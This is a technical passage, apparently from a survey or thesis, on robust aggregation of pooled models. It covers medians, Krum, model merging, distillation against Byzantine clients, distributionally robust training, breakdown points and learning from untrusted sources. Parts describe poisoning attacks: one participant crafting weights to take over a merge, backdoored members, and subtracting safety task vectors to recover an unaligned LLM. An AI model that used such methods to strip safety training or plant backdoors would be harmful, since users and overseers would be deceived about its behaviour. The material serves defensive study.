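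### Four robust rules

Suppose five people each send a value for the same quantity. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average about 1.08. The fifth sends 20, which raises the mean to 4.86. The fifth person can move the mean to any value by sending a different number.

The median is the middle value after sorting, here 1.1. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end gives 1.13. When each contribution is a long list of numbers, such as a network's weights, applying either rule to each position separately gives the coordinate-wise median or the coordinate-wise trimmed mean.

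The geometric median treats each list as one point in space. It is the point y with the smallest total distance to the contributions Y_1 to Y_n:

$$\arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Y_i-y\rVert$$

The distances are not squared, so a contribution pulls on y with the same force however far away it is. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

Krum, a rule from 2017, returns one of the n contributions unchanged. The user sets f, the number of bad contributions to allow for. For each contribution, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then returns the contribution with the lowest total. In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so Krum uses two neighbours. It returns 1.0, which has a total of 0.02, while the total for 20 is about 707.

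| Rule | Fifth value is 20 | Fifth value is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.86 | 400.86 |
| Median, geometric median | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All of these rules work only if most contributors are honest and their values lie close together. The rules limit the damage from bad contributions without identifying them, so someone who sends 1.3 in bad faith looks the same as an honest contributor. If the honest values were −40, 0.9, 6 and 300, a median would still return a number, but we would learn very little from it.

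### Weights of unrelated models

Averaging the weights of a pool of models can fail even when every model is good. In tests by Hu and colleagues, an average of ten clean models was slightly better than training from scratch on 5-shot tasks, but an average of a hundred was clearly worse. With one example per class, even the average of ten models gave no benefit, scoring 27.99% against 28.59% from scratch. The loss was largest on VGG-Flower, where the average of the full pool scored 32.78% on 5-shot tasks, compared with 48.18% for training from scratch.

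The weights of such models do not correspond, partly because the order of the filters in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two filters, and also swap the connections that carry their outputs to the next layer, the network computes exactly the same function. For a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a nonlinearity ρ, any reordering P of the hidden units gives

$$W_2\,\rho(W_1x)=(W_2P^{\top})\,\rho(PW_1x)$$

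A Conv4 network has 32 filters in each of four blocks, so the same function can be represented with the filters in more than 10¹⁴¹ different orders. Two models may both have a filter for stripes, one in position 3 and the other in position 17. Averaging the filters in position 3 then blends a stripe filter with an unrelated one.

This may also explain why the average got worse as the pool grew. Suppose the weights at one position are unrelated and scatter around zero with standard deviation σ. The mean of n such weights has standard deviation σ/√n, which is about a third of σ for ten models and a tenth for a hundred, so the learned patterns largely cancel. Batch normalisation can restore the scale of the signals but not the patterns. A median has the same problem, since its standard deviation for a hundred normally distributed weights is about 0.125σ, compared with 0.1σ for the mean.

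Krum avoids the blending because it returns one model intact. But this leaves the learner with only one five-class classifier out of a hundred, and Krum's choice has little to do with quality. The squared distance between two unrelated weight vectors is roughly the sum of their squared lengths, so Krum tends to pick models with small weights. Hu and colleagues made their low-accuracy models with learning rates as low as 0.00001, which would leave a network close to its initial weights. Weights usually grow during training, so Krum might well pick one of these barely trained networks.

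A program can try to reorder one network's filters to match another's before combining the two networks. This is reasonable when both learned the same task, but a digit classifier and an otter classifier may have few matching filters, and their outputs stand for different classes.

### Fine-tuned copies of one base

Model merging avoids this problem because fine-tuning usually changes the base network's filters without moving them to other positions. Write θ₀ for the weights of the base and τ_i for the change that fine-tuning made to copy i, often called a task vector. The simplest merge is

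$$\theta_{merged}=\theta_0+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

A plain average still gives every member a great deal of power. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, spell out how one participant can take over an average of N sets of weights. If participant j wants the result to be some network w̃ and knows what the others will send, it is enough to send

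$$w_j=N\tilde w-\sum_{i\neq j}w_i$$

They study federated learning, but the algebra is the same for a merge, where an attacker may be able to download the other members. A coordinate-wise median blocks this attack because, as long as most members are honest, the median at each position lies within the range of the honest members' values.

A member can also make a merged model less safe without any attack. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges two instruction-tuned language models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its untuned base model. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, safety scores fell as the share of base weights rose, then levelled off at about the base models' scores of 43 to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed. The paper argues that a public base model is a "Safety Floor", so merging with it adds no new risk to the community.

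That argument doesn't cover a member that someone has made less safe than the base. Such a member is easy to produce. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the safety-training task vector from a tuned model can recover an unaligned variant.

Dilution can also help. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and reports that this reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task. But the remaining damage in a merge can be hard to measure. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models whose internal representations measurably drift from those of the safe member, even though their answers often stay below the toxicity threshold for a refusal. A backdoored member would be even harder to notice, because it behaves normally until the trigger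 appears.

Existing merging rules mostly deal with conflicts between useful models. TIES-Merging, as *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) summarises it, trims small parameter changes and then resolves conflicts in sign. SafeMERGE merges selectively, layer by layer, to preserve safety training. Neither was designed to withstand a deliberately harmful model, and replacing the average with a median has its own drawback.

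Suppose five members change the same weight by 0.00, 0.01, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.80. The mean is 0.16 and the median is 0.01. Using the median removes the sabotage if the fifth member is malicious, but it removes a useful skill if the fifth is the only member that learned to read medical notes and it needs this weight to do so. TIES keeps the large change. Once it has trimmed the four small changes, only the large one is left to average, so that change enters the merge at full strength, apart from any overall scaling, whether it is sabotage or a skill.

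A robust rule such as the median suits models that were all trained for the same task, because a large change in only one of them is then suspicious. But people usually merge models to combine different skills, and then the weights alone don't show whether an unusual model is valuable or harmful.

### Predictions on shared classes

Models that predict the same classes can be compared without matching their weights, so the learner can aggregate their predicted probabilities and train a student network on the result. This is distillation from several teachers. Roux and colleagues tested it in federated learning with 20 clients. In each of ten rounds, the clients trained on private data and then sent the server their class probabilities for a public set of unlabelled pictures. The server averaged the probabilities and trained its own network on the averages.

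The difference from averaging weights was large. Under a simple attack in which bad clients sent random noise as weights, weight averaging collapsed with 10% bad clients. With averaged predictions, accuracy fell only slightly when 45% of the clients sent the same random label for each picture. The attacks differ, so this is not a like-for-like comparison, but Roux and colleagues give two good reasons to expect a gap. Bad clients can influence the student only through its training targets, and those targets are bounded. Weights can take any value, whereas probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so two predictions are never more than √2 apart. If α is the share of bad clients, the error in the gradient for a picture is at most

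$$\sqrt{2}\,C\,\alpha$$

where C depends on the student's weights and the picture but not on the predictions.

This bound limits the harm at each step, but the harm can still be severe. Roux and colleagues designed two stronger attacks. In one, the bad clients put all their probability on the class to which the honest clients give the lowest probability. In the other, they choose the class least similar to the honest clients' top prediction, so a picture of a ship might get the label "dog". The table shows the student's accuracy on CINIC-10, a ten-class image benchmark, with nine bad clients out of 20. With no bad clients, its accuracy was 80.2%.

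| What the bad clients send | Mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random label | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Least likely class | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Least similar class | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

In all three attacks, with 45% bad clients, a wrong class leads the average unless the honest clients give the right class at least 82 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. Random labels are still much less harmful, probably because the wrong label varies from picture to picture, so much of the effect cancels over the whole set, as with scattered labelling mistakes. The stronger attacks give similar pictures the same wrong label, and the student can learn that pattern.

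The table omits the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean because their results may not be valid probability distributions. If three clients are certain of three different classes, the median probability of every class is zero. The geometric median avoids this problem. Cronus, an earlier defence, finds the direction in which the predictions vary most, on the assumption that coordinated attackers will increase the variation along it. It discards the most extreme quarter of the predictions along that direction, recalculates the direction, and repeats until half remain.

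ExpGuard, which Roux and colleagues propose, is a learned average. It scores each client on the whole public set instead of one picture at a time, and it keeps a record from round to round. If σ_i is the outlier score of client i, the update to its weight p_i is

$$p_i \leftarrow p_i\,e^{-\sigma_i}$$

Small differences therefore add up. A client whose score is 0.5 higher than another's in every round has less than 1% of the other's weight after ten rounds. A pool of fixed models has no rounds, but the learner could build a similar record by running the models on many unlabelled pictures.

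ExpGuard is weaker against attackers who hide by copying, for each picture, whichever honest client's prediction would do the most damage. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy without attackers was 66.8%, ExpGuard's accuracy was 62.1% under the ordinary least-similar-class attack and 46.4% under the hidden version. The plain mean withstood the hidden attacks slightly better. In a public pool, an attacker could prepare a similar attack in advance by downloading the other models and training a new one on their most damaging predictions.

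Roux and colleagues also gave all honest clients data from the same distribution. They note that when clients' data differ, it is harder to tell a malicious contribution from an unusual but valuable one. This probably matters for models from strangers, who rarely have the same data.

### Learned source weights

Multi-source adaptation fits such pools more closely because it is designed for models that differ. A learner receives several source models and unlabelled pictures of a new kind, such as sketches when the sources were trained on photographs. *Unsupervised Multi-source Domain Adaptation Without Access to Source Data* (2021) introduces DECISION, a method that combines source models without their training data and allows for sources that may not be positively correlated with the target.

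*Concurrent Subsidiary Supervision for Unsupervised Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2022) compares DECISION with a baseline that has the source data and treats all sources as one. On the Office-Home benchmark, DECISION averaged 75.5% and the baseline 66.9%. On the larger DomainNet, the figures were 45.9% and 44.4%. One of DomainNet's six domains consists of quick doodles, which is close to an unhelpful source. When photographs were the target and doodles were among the sources, the gap was only 0.3 points (67.5% to 67.2%). These results do not isolate the value of learned weights, because DECISION also adapts the models to the new pictures. The benchmarks also do not test false labels, because none of the sources is deliberately mislabelled.

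How would learned weights treat a falsely labelled source? Without target labels, the learner needs an indirect sign of quality. A common one in this field is that predictions should be confident for each picture and varied across pictures. If p(x) is the weighted average prediction for picture x, p̄ is its average over m pictures, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the learner minimises

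$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}H(p(x))-H(\bar p)$$

Swapping the names of the classes leaves every entropy unchanged. A model that labels every otter a seal and every seal an otter therefore scores exactly as well on its own as the correct model.

Only disagreement with other sources can expose a source that has swapped two class names. Suppose nine sources are certain that a picture shows an otter and one is certain it shows a seal. Equal weights give a prediction of 90% otter, and shifting weight towards the nine makes the prediction more confident. If the nine had swapped the names and the one had not, the same step would shift weight towards the nine bad sources. An average learned with this objective therefore still depends on agreement among honest sources, much as a median does.

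### Updates to the meta-learner

The pools in data-free meta-learning have neither matching weights nor matching outputs, but their effects on the meta-learner do have a common format. Each pseudo task T_i produces a gradient

$$g_i=\nabla_\theta L_{outer}(T_i;\theta)$$

Every g_i is a list of proposed changes to the same weights θ, so a program can compare gradients from a digit classifier and an otter classifier. TDFML already draws its models in batches, so replacing the average gradient with a median would take only a small code change. Hu and colleagues compare TDFML with weight averaging, weight fusion and several methods for reducing forgetting, but they do not test a median, trimmed mean or Krum on the updates. We therefore have to predict the effect of these rules from how they behave.

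Good tasks can call for very different changes, which may cause trouble. In an extreme case, four good tasks each need a change of size 1 in a different weight. A fifth task, made from a digit classifier, produces almost no gradient because the meta-learner already classifies digits well.

- The coordinate-wise median is zero for every weight, so the meta-learner learns nothing.
- Krum returns the update from the digit task. With f = 1, its total is about 2.0, against 3.0 for each good update, because a small update is closer to all the others.
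- The geometric median changes each of the four weights by about 0.14, and the plain mean changes them by 0.20. Both move in the right direction, but the robust rule is the more cautious one here and has removed nothing harmful.

Real gradients will overlap more than this, though how much has to be measured. Early in training, a foreign task may also produce a large gradient that a robust rule would rightly limit. *Task Groupings Regularization* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that tasks from dissimilar models pull the meta-learner in conflicting directions, although the paper does not consider sabotage.

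They also found that some dissimilarity is useful. They trained a meta-learner on one Conv4 model, then added a second model and measured the change in accuracy on new tasks. Accuracy did not improve significantly when the second model had exactly the same classes or the same architecture as the first. More varied models brought higher gains, but accuracy could suffer when the two models had no classes in common or the second was a much larger ResNet-50. A rule that discards unusual updates may therefore discard some of the most useful honest ones.

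Wei and colleagues' method does nearly the opposite of robust aggregation. It groups the most dissimilar models together and encourages updates that suit all of them. This raised accuracy over earlier methods by 5.54 points on CIFAR-FS and 6.70 on MiniImageNet. However, if a group contained a falsely labelled model, the method would also encourage updates that suit the foreign task.

Averaging updates in small random groups before taking the median would make the honest contributions more alike, but one bad update contaminates its whole group. At a 20% pollution rate, 36% of pairs and 49% of groups of three contain a bad update, so groups of three leave only a slim clean majority. At 40%, even pairs are too large, because 64% of them are contaminated.

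Recombination causes the same difficulty in TDFML. Once more than about 13% of stored tasks are bad, more than half of the recombined five-class tasks contain at least one bad class. A median over those tasks would then lack a clean majority, although a task with one bad class in five is only partly bad. Applying the median only to new tasks would be safer, because each comes from a single model.

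A record like ExpGuard's could help separate a model's usual behaviour from the noise of one task, but TDFML provides few observations of each model. It runs for 60,000 iterations with new tasks every 200, which makes 300 batches of new tasks. If each batch used four models from a pool of 100, each model would appear about twelve times. The record would also measure only how unusual a model's updates are, and judging whether they help requires an outside standard of success.

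### When "robust" means guarding against the worst case

One of the earliest data-free meta-learning methods already has "robust" in its name, but in a different sense. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-learning without data via Wasserstein distributionally-robust model fusion*, train a network that fuses all the models in a pool into one set of starting weights. A network of this kind, whose output is another network's weights, is called a hypernetwork. The training is "distributionally robust" in the worst-case sense described earlier. If P is the observed distribution of tasks, Q an alternative and ρ the largest allowed distance between them, the general form is

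$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\,D(Q\Vert P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta;Z)]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on an example Z. The inner step shifts weight towards the examples with the highest loss. This is sensible if those examples are rare but genuine, such as an uncommon kind of animal, but if they are errors, it gives the errors more weight.

With clean pools, the fusion method did little better than training from scratch and far worse than PURER. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it peaked at 36.21% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks. They report no result for it with a polluted pool. Wang and colleagues diversify the representations of the models' tasks to cover a broad range, so a foreign model might get more influence because it is different. This is an inference from the method's aim, and no experiment in the work discussed here has shown it.

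The conflict is well documented for ordinary data. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. Worst-case training was less accurate than ordinary training and much less stable. After they removed the 1,000 highest-loss examples from the 5,049 in the training set, worst-case training became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data then hurt ordinary training only slightly but worst-case training badly.

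Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest loss and applies worst-case training to the rest. Suppose a batch has eight good tasks with losses between 0.5 and 2, and two bad ones with a loss of 5. Worst-case training on the hardest fifth would use only the two bad tasks. DORO with ε = 20% drops those two and concentrates on the hardest of the other eight. With ε = 10%, one bad task would remain and dominate training. The user must therefore set ε at least as high as the true share of outliers, which is usually unknown.

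*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) builds the same kind of filter into another worst-case method. Its convergence result depends on the filter eventually removing the outliers' destabilising effect. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence, and shows that DORO's filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

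In data-free meta-learning, high loss is a particularly poor sign of a bad task. PURER and TDFML deliberately make tasks hard for the meta-learner, so a good model can produce a task with high loss. Tasks from mislabelled digit classifiers can have low loss because digits are easy to tell apart, and the meta-learner can also solve tasks from low-accuracy models by learning arbitrary patterns. If applied to these tasks, DORO's filter could discard the hard ones from good otter classifiers and keep the easy ones from mislabelled digit classifiers.

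## How large a bad share can any learner tolerate?

Suppose 100 people report the height of a tower, but only fifty are honest. Fifty say it is about 90 metres and fifty say about 120. A learner would receive the same reports whichever group was honest, so any rule that gives the right answer in one case gives the wrong answer in the other.

A learner with no information beyond the sources cannot tolerate a bad share of one half. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives the general argument that the bad data may have the same distribution as the good data but with a very different mean, so the learner cannot tell which half is good. Below one half, a learner can sometimes do well, depending on how much data each source supplies and how similar the honest sources are.

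### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure a rule's tolerance by its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can move the result as far as an attacker likes. *Breakdown and groups* credits the idea to Frank Hampel, who introduced it in 1968. The breakdown point of the mean of n values is 1/n, because one bad value is enough. The median of 100 values has a breakdown point of 50%, because with 49 bad values the two middle values still lie within the range of the honest ones.

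No rule can exceed one half if it moves with the data, meaning that adding c to every value adds c to the result. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* outlines a short proof. Take 2k values. Let sample A be the same values with c added to the first half, and let sample B be the same values with c subtracted from the second half. Each sample leaves half of the original values intact. But A is just B with c added to every value, so for any such rule T

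$$T(A)=T(B)+c$$

The two results are c apart, so one of them must be at least c/2 from the original result. Since c can be as large as we like, changing half of the values is enough to break the rule.

A rule that ignores the data escapes this limit. If it always returns 7, its breakdown point is one, but it is useless.

The definition needs some adjustment for classifiers, because their accuracy can't go to infinity. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Davies and Gather, 2005) discusses a broader version, in which a result has also broken down if bad data can push it to a value unrelated to the good data. A classifier that gives whatever answers an attacker chose would count as broken in this sense.

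### Why large sources help more than many sources

The breakdown point does not measure the damage from bad shares below it, so we also need error bounds. In what follows, N is the number of sources, m is the number of samples from each, and ε is the share of bad sources, which in a model pool would be the pollution rate.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, study a problem like learning which words people type on their phones. Each honest user supplies m words, drawn from a distribution within distance η of the true one. (The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability.) Bad users can send anything, and can look at the honest data before they choose it. With enough users, the learner can recover the true distribution with an error of at most a constant times

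$$\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Qiao and Valiant prove this only for ε below 1/900, although they say the proof would allow slightly more. They also prove that for any ε below one half, no algorithm can reliably get the error below

$$2\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2m}}$$

even with infinitely many users. With 20% bad users, 100 words each and identical honest users, this minimum is about 0.014. Collecting 400 words from each user halves it, while adding more users does not change it.

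The proof uses a milder form of the symmetry argument. Qiao and Valiant construct two possible true distributions and choose the bad batches so that the full mixture of good and bad batches is identical in both cases. Larger batches make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so a fixed share of bad users can hide only a smaller difference between them.

Their main algorithm takes time exponential in the number of possible words. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) and *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) look for faster methods when the distribution has additional structure.

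*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for classifiers. It was already known that if an attacker can alter each example in a single dataset with probability ε, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε/(1 − ε), however large the dataset. For ε = 20%, that limit is 25%. The paper shows that if the attacker instead controls 20% of the sources and the others remain intact, a learner's error can get arbitrarily close to the best possible, provided each source is large enough. ("PAC", for "probably approximately correct", is the standard name for this kind of guarantee.) The proof uses a simple filter and covers any bad share below one half.

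1. For each pair of datasets S_i and S_j, the learner finds the classifier h whose error rates R_i(h) and R_j(h) on the two datasets differ most. The size of the difference is called the discrepancy:

$$d(S_i,S_j)=\sup_{h}\,|R_i(h)-R_j(h)|$$

2. It keeps a source if the discrepancy is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources.
3. It trains on all the sources it kept.

Honest sources pass because they all draw from the same distribution, so the discrepancies between them shrink as m grows. A bad source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source, in which case training on it does little harm. The learner does not need to know ε.

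Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error above the best possible is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)Nm}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt m}$$

With 100 sources of 500 examples each, 20 of them bad, this comes to about 0.014, compared with 0.045 for a learner that uses one honest source alone. So an honest participant benefits from sharing data even when some others are malicious. Doubling the number of sources would lower the figure only to 0.012, while doubling the size of each would lower it to 0.010. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that the error can't always go to zero as the number of sources grows if the number of examples in each stays fixed.

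The bound assumes the attacker controls a fixed set of sources. If the attacker can inspect all the data before choosing which sources to replace, the last term contains the fourth root of ε instead of ε, so 0.2 becomes 0.67. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that this increase is an artefact of their proof.

The learner must also keep the sources separate. If it merges their data, then for any single-dataset method it applies, there are cases where 20% of the sources are bad and the error has more than a 5% chance of exceeding 3%, no matter how much data each source supplies.

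### When most of the data is bad

Suppose only 20 of 100 data points are good. The other 80 could form four clusters of 20, each as plausible as the real one. The learner can't identify the real cluster, but it can return all five centres and guarantee that one is close to the truth. Returning a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate, is called list-decodable learning.

Charikar and colleagues prove such a guarantee for estimating a mean. If γ is the share of good points and σ bounds their standard deviation in every direction, the learner can return a list whose length is at most a constant times 1/γ. With high probability, at least one entry is within a constant times

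$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\gamma)}{\gamma}}$$

of the true mean. The bad points can be anything. Those that resemble the good points can bias the answer only a little, and those that are very different end up in other clusters. When γ is at least 0.51, the learner can return a single answer.

The learner needs some trusted data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model, and estimate that about log M trusted points are enough to choose among M candidates. But the trusted points cannot improve the candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the answer chosen with trusted data was also poor.

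List decoding might suit some polluted model pools. Suppose a pool has 20 CIFAR-FS models and 80 falsely labelled ones, 16 from each of the five foreign datasets. If a learner could sort the models by how their synthetic images look, it could train one meta-learner per group and return six candidates. None of the work discussed here tests this, and an attacker could defeat it by using models whose images resemble the good models' images.

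### Tasks that differ but share features

The results so far require honest sources to agree on one answer, but honest models in data-free meta-learning have different tasks. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) studies a closer setting. Each of N tasks is a linear regression with p inputs and m examples. The honest tasks have different coefficients, but their outputs depend on only d combinations of the inputs, which are nearly the same from task to task. A share ε of the tasks are outliers, whose data may be arbitrary.

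If the honest tasks have coefficients of similar size, the guarantee of Tian and colleagues requires

$$\varepsilon\le \frac{c}{d^{3/2}}$$

where c is a small constant that they do not specify. Even if c were 1, the limit would be 12.5% for four shared combinations and 1.6% for sixteen. A likely reason is that honest tasks spread their information over all d combinations, while outliers can concentrate on one.

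Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error on an honest task is then at most the smaller of

$$d\sqrt{\frac{p}{mN}}+\frac{d}{\sqrt m}+\sqrt d\,h+\varepsilon\,d^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac pm}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac pm}$$

Here h measures how much the shared combinations vary between honest tasks. The longer expression is the error from learning the tasks together, and its last term is the error the outliers add. The shorter expression is the error from learning each task alone. The method is therefore never much worse than ignoring the other tasks. This protection comes from a final step that adjusts each task's coefficients using that task's own data.

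The true limit may be less strict. Tian and colleagues prove that outliers can force an error of about εd/√m, which is √(dp) times smaller than the outlier term in their guarantee. With 100 inputs and four shared combinations, it is 20 times smaller.

Tian and colleagues also require the honest tasks to be diverse enough to cover all d combinations. Model pools probably need similar diversity, because replacing good models could leave some useful features that no model in the pool has learned.

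### Trusted reference data removes the one-half limit

In the tower example, one trustworthy measurement of 91 metres would establish the height even if 90 of the 100 people had said 120. The learner no longer needs an honest majority because it can compare each source with something outside the pool.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, turn this idea into a method for weighting datasets. They compute the discrepancy between each source S_i and a small trusted set S_T. For a yes-or-no task, they flip the labels of one of the two datasets and train a classifier on both together. If it fits well, some classifier performs well on one original dataset and badly on the other, so the discrepancy is large. They then choose weights w_i, which are non-negative and sum to one, by minimising

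$$\sum_i w_i\,d(S_i,S_T)+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{m_i}}$$

The first part favours sources that resemble the trusted set, and the second favours spreading the weight over many examples. A large λ gives almost the same result as merging all the data. With λ near zero, nearly all the weight goes to the closest source, which is the trusted set itself if the learner includes it. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation on the trusted set and assume nothing about how many sources are bad.

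They tested the method on animal photographs, with one trusted set of 500 images and 59 other sources of the same size. The task was to recognise an attribute such as "black". They damaged some sources by, for example, shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 85 attributes and six kinds of damage, there were 510 settings. The table shows the number of settings in which the weighted method was clearly better than each alternative. It was never clearly worse in these comparisons.

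| Bad sources out of 59 | Better than trusted set alone | Better than merging all data | Better than geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 | 32 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 | 338 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 | 504 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 | 497 |

The geometric median of separately trained classifiers did about as well as the weighted method in most settings with 10 of the 59 sources bad, but usually fell behind once more than half were bad. Even with 50 bad sources, the weighted method usually learned something useful from the other nine. When all 59 were bad, it did no better than training on the trusted set alone, which is the best one could hope for.

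The method also helped when sources were honest but differed from one another. Konstantinov and Lampert used reviews of 957 Amazon products to predict whether a review was positive, with 100 trusted reviews of the target product and 100 reviews of each of the others. The weighted method had an error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for merging all the reviews. Three median-based methods did worse than merging, with errors of 32.5% to 32.9%.

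### How many trusted examples are enough?

Suppose a learner has two candidate classifiers and wants to know which is better. It runs both on the same n trusted examples. For each example, let D be 1 if only candidate A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. If A's true accuracy is higher by Δ, the average of D will be close to Δ, and the learner picks the wrong candidate only if this average is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of independent values with a limited range, gives

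$$P(\bar D\le 0)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\Delta^2}{2^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

The 2² in the denominator comes from the range of D, which runs from −1 to 1. To keep the risk of a wrong choice at or below δ, it is enough to have

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

For a gap of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this is 2 × 2.996 / 0.0025, or about 2,400 examples. A 10-point gap needs about 600 and a 1-point gap about 60,000.

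The number of examples needed to pick the best candidate depends much less on the number of candidates than on the gap between the best and the rest. If the best candidate leads each of the others by at least 5 points, about 3,500 examples are enough to pick it from five candidates, and about 6,100 are enough to pick it from a hundred. This matches the logarithmic growth that Charikar and colleagues describe.

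Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which the candidates disagree on nearly every example. If they disagree on only 20% of examples, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 210 examples, based on a normal approximation.

Even that is far more than many users of data-free meta-learning would have. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 labelled pictures, which by Hoeffding's inequality are enough to detect only a gap of at least 49 points. The meta-learner also needs those pictures for adaptation, because they are the support set. To compare two meta-learners, a user needs many separate tasks, because query pictures from the same task share a support set and their results are not independent.

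### Why these bounds don't give a safe pollution rate

None of these theorems tells us what pollution rate a model pool can tolerate, because two of their main assumptions fail.

These bounds assume independent samples from each source, but a pre-trained model gives the learner only its weights or its answers to queries. Inversion can make thousands of images from one model, but they are not independent draws from its training data and add no information that the model doesn't already contain. Terms such as ε/√m therefore need not shrink as the learner generates more images.

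Most of the theorems also assume that honest sources estimate the same thing. In Qiao and Valiant's bound, the difference η between honest sources enters the error directly. A classifier for otters and one for tractors have training pictures that don't overlap at all, so η is at its maximum and the bound is useless. The pairwise filter of Konstantinov and colleagues would also fail, because class numbers don't correspond across models, so two honest models could look completely incompatible. Weighting by discrepancy from a trusted set has the same problem. An accurate tractor classifier may be useful to the meta-learner, but its data look nothing like a trusted set of otters and seals. Automatic model selection, the trust filter of Hu and colleagues, instead evaluates a model by its effect on the meta-learner.

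Tian and colleagues allow honest tasks to differ, but they require examples from every task and a linear or nearly linear structure. PURER lacks their safeguard against doing worse than learning each task alone, and it can do worse than training from scratch even with a clean pool.

Pools are also small compared with the range of possible tasks. Hu and colleagues point out that data for 60 classes is enough to construct about 5.5 million different 5-way tasks. A pool of 100 models supplies only 100 tasks. Even if most models in the pool are honest, there may be too few honest models related to a given class to form a majority there.

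In the experiments with polluted pools, TDFML's 1-shot accuracy without the trust filter declines gradually between pollution rates of 40% and 80%, with no abrupt change at 50%, and stays above that of training from scratch. This is consistent with the symmetry argument, which is about the worst case, because the bad models in these experiments do not mirror the good ones.

A pool could come much closer to that worst case without any attacker. Suppose half of the models classify animals and half classify furniture, and all of them are accurate and trained on colour photographs. The furniture models would be unhelpful to someone who wants to recognise rare birds, and the animal models would be unhelpful to someone who wants to recognise chairs. Both users have the same pool, so the learner needs information about the target task to know which half to use.

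## Can trusted examples help the learner find the bad models as it trains?

Automatic model selection, the trust filter in TDFML, gets its information about the target from two small labelled tasks. Hu and colleagues give every model in the pool a weight and train the meta-learner on a few models at a time. After each round, they raise or lower those models' weights according to the meta-learner's score on the two tasks. The filter improved accuracy at every pollution rate they tested, but recovered only about 20 to 35% of the accuracy lost to falsely labelled models.

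The two validation tasks use real, correctly labelled pictures of classes that appear neither in the pool nor in the final test. For 5-way 5-shot tasks with 15 query pictures per class, a common number in this field, the two tasks need 200 pictures. Testing every model directly would require pictures of each model's own classes, which Hu and colleagues consider impractical for a large pool. Two tasks can serve a pool of any size because they test the meta-learner rather than the individual models.

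### How the weights change

The weights w_i can be any numbers. A softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

One round then goes as follows.

1. The program selects a batch of models.
2. It inverts each one into a new pseudo task, trains the meta-learner on these tasks and offers them to the memory of past tasks.
3. The meta-learner adapts to the two validation tasks, and its average accuracy on their query pictures is the reward R.
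4. The program compares R with a baseline b, the average of all past rewards, and updates the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w+(R-b)\,\nabla_w\log\pi$$

Here π is the probability of the selection, which Hu and colleagues define as the product of the selected models' probabilities. This rule is REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning. They use it because it needs only the value of the reward, not its derivative with respect to the weights, which doesn't exist because a model is either in the batch or not.

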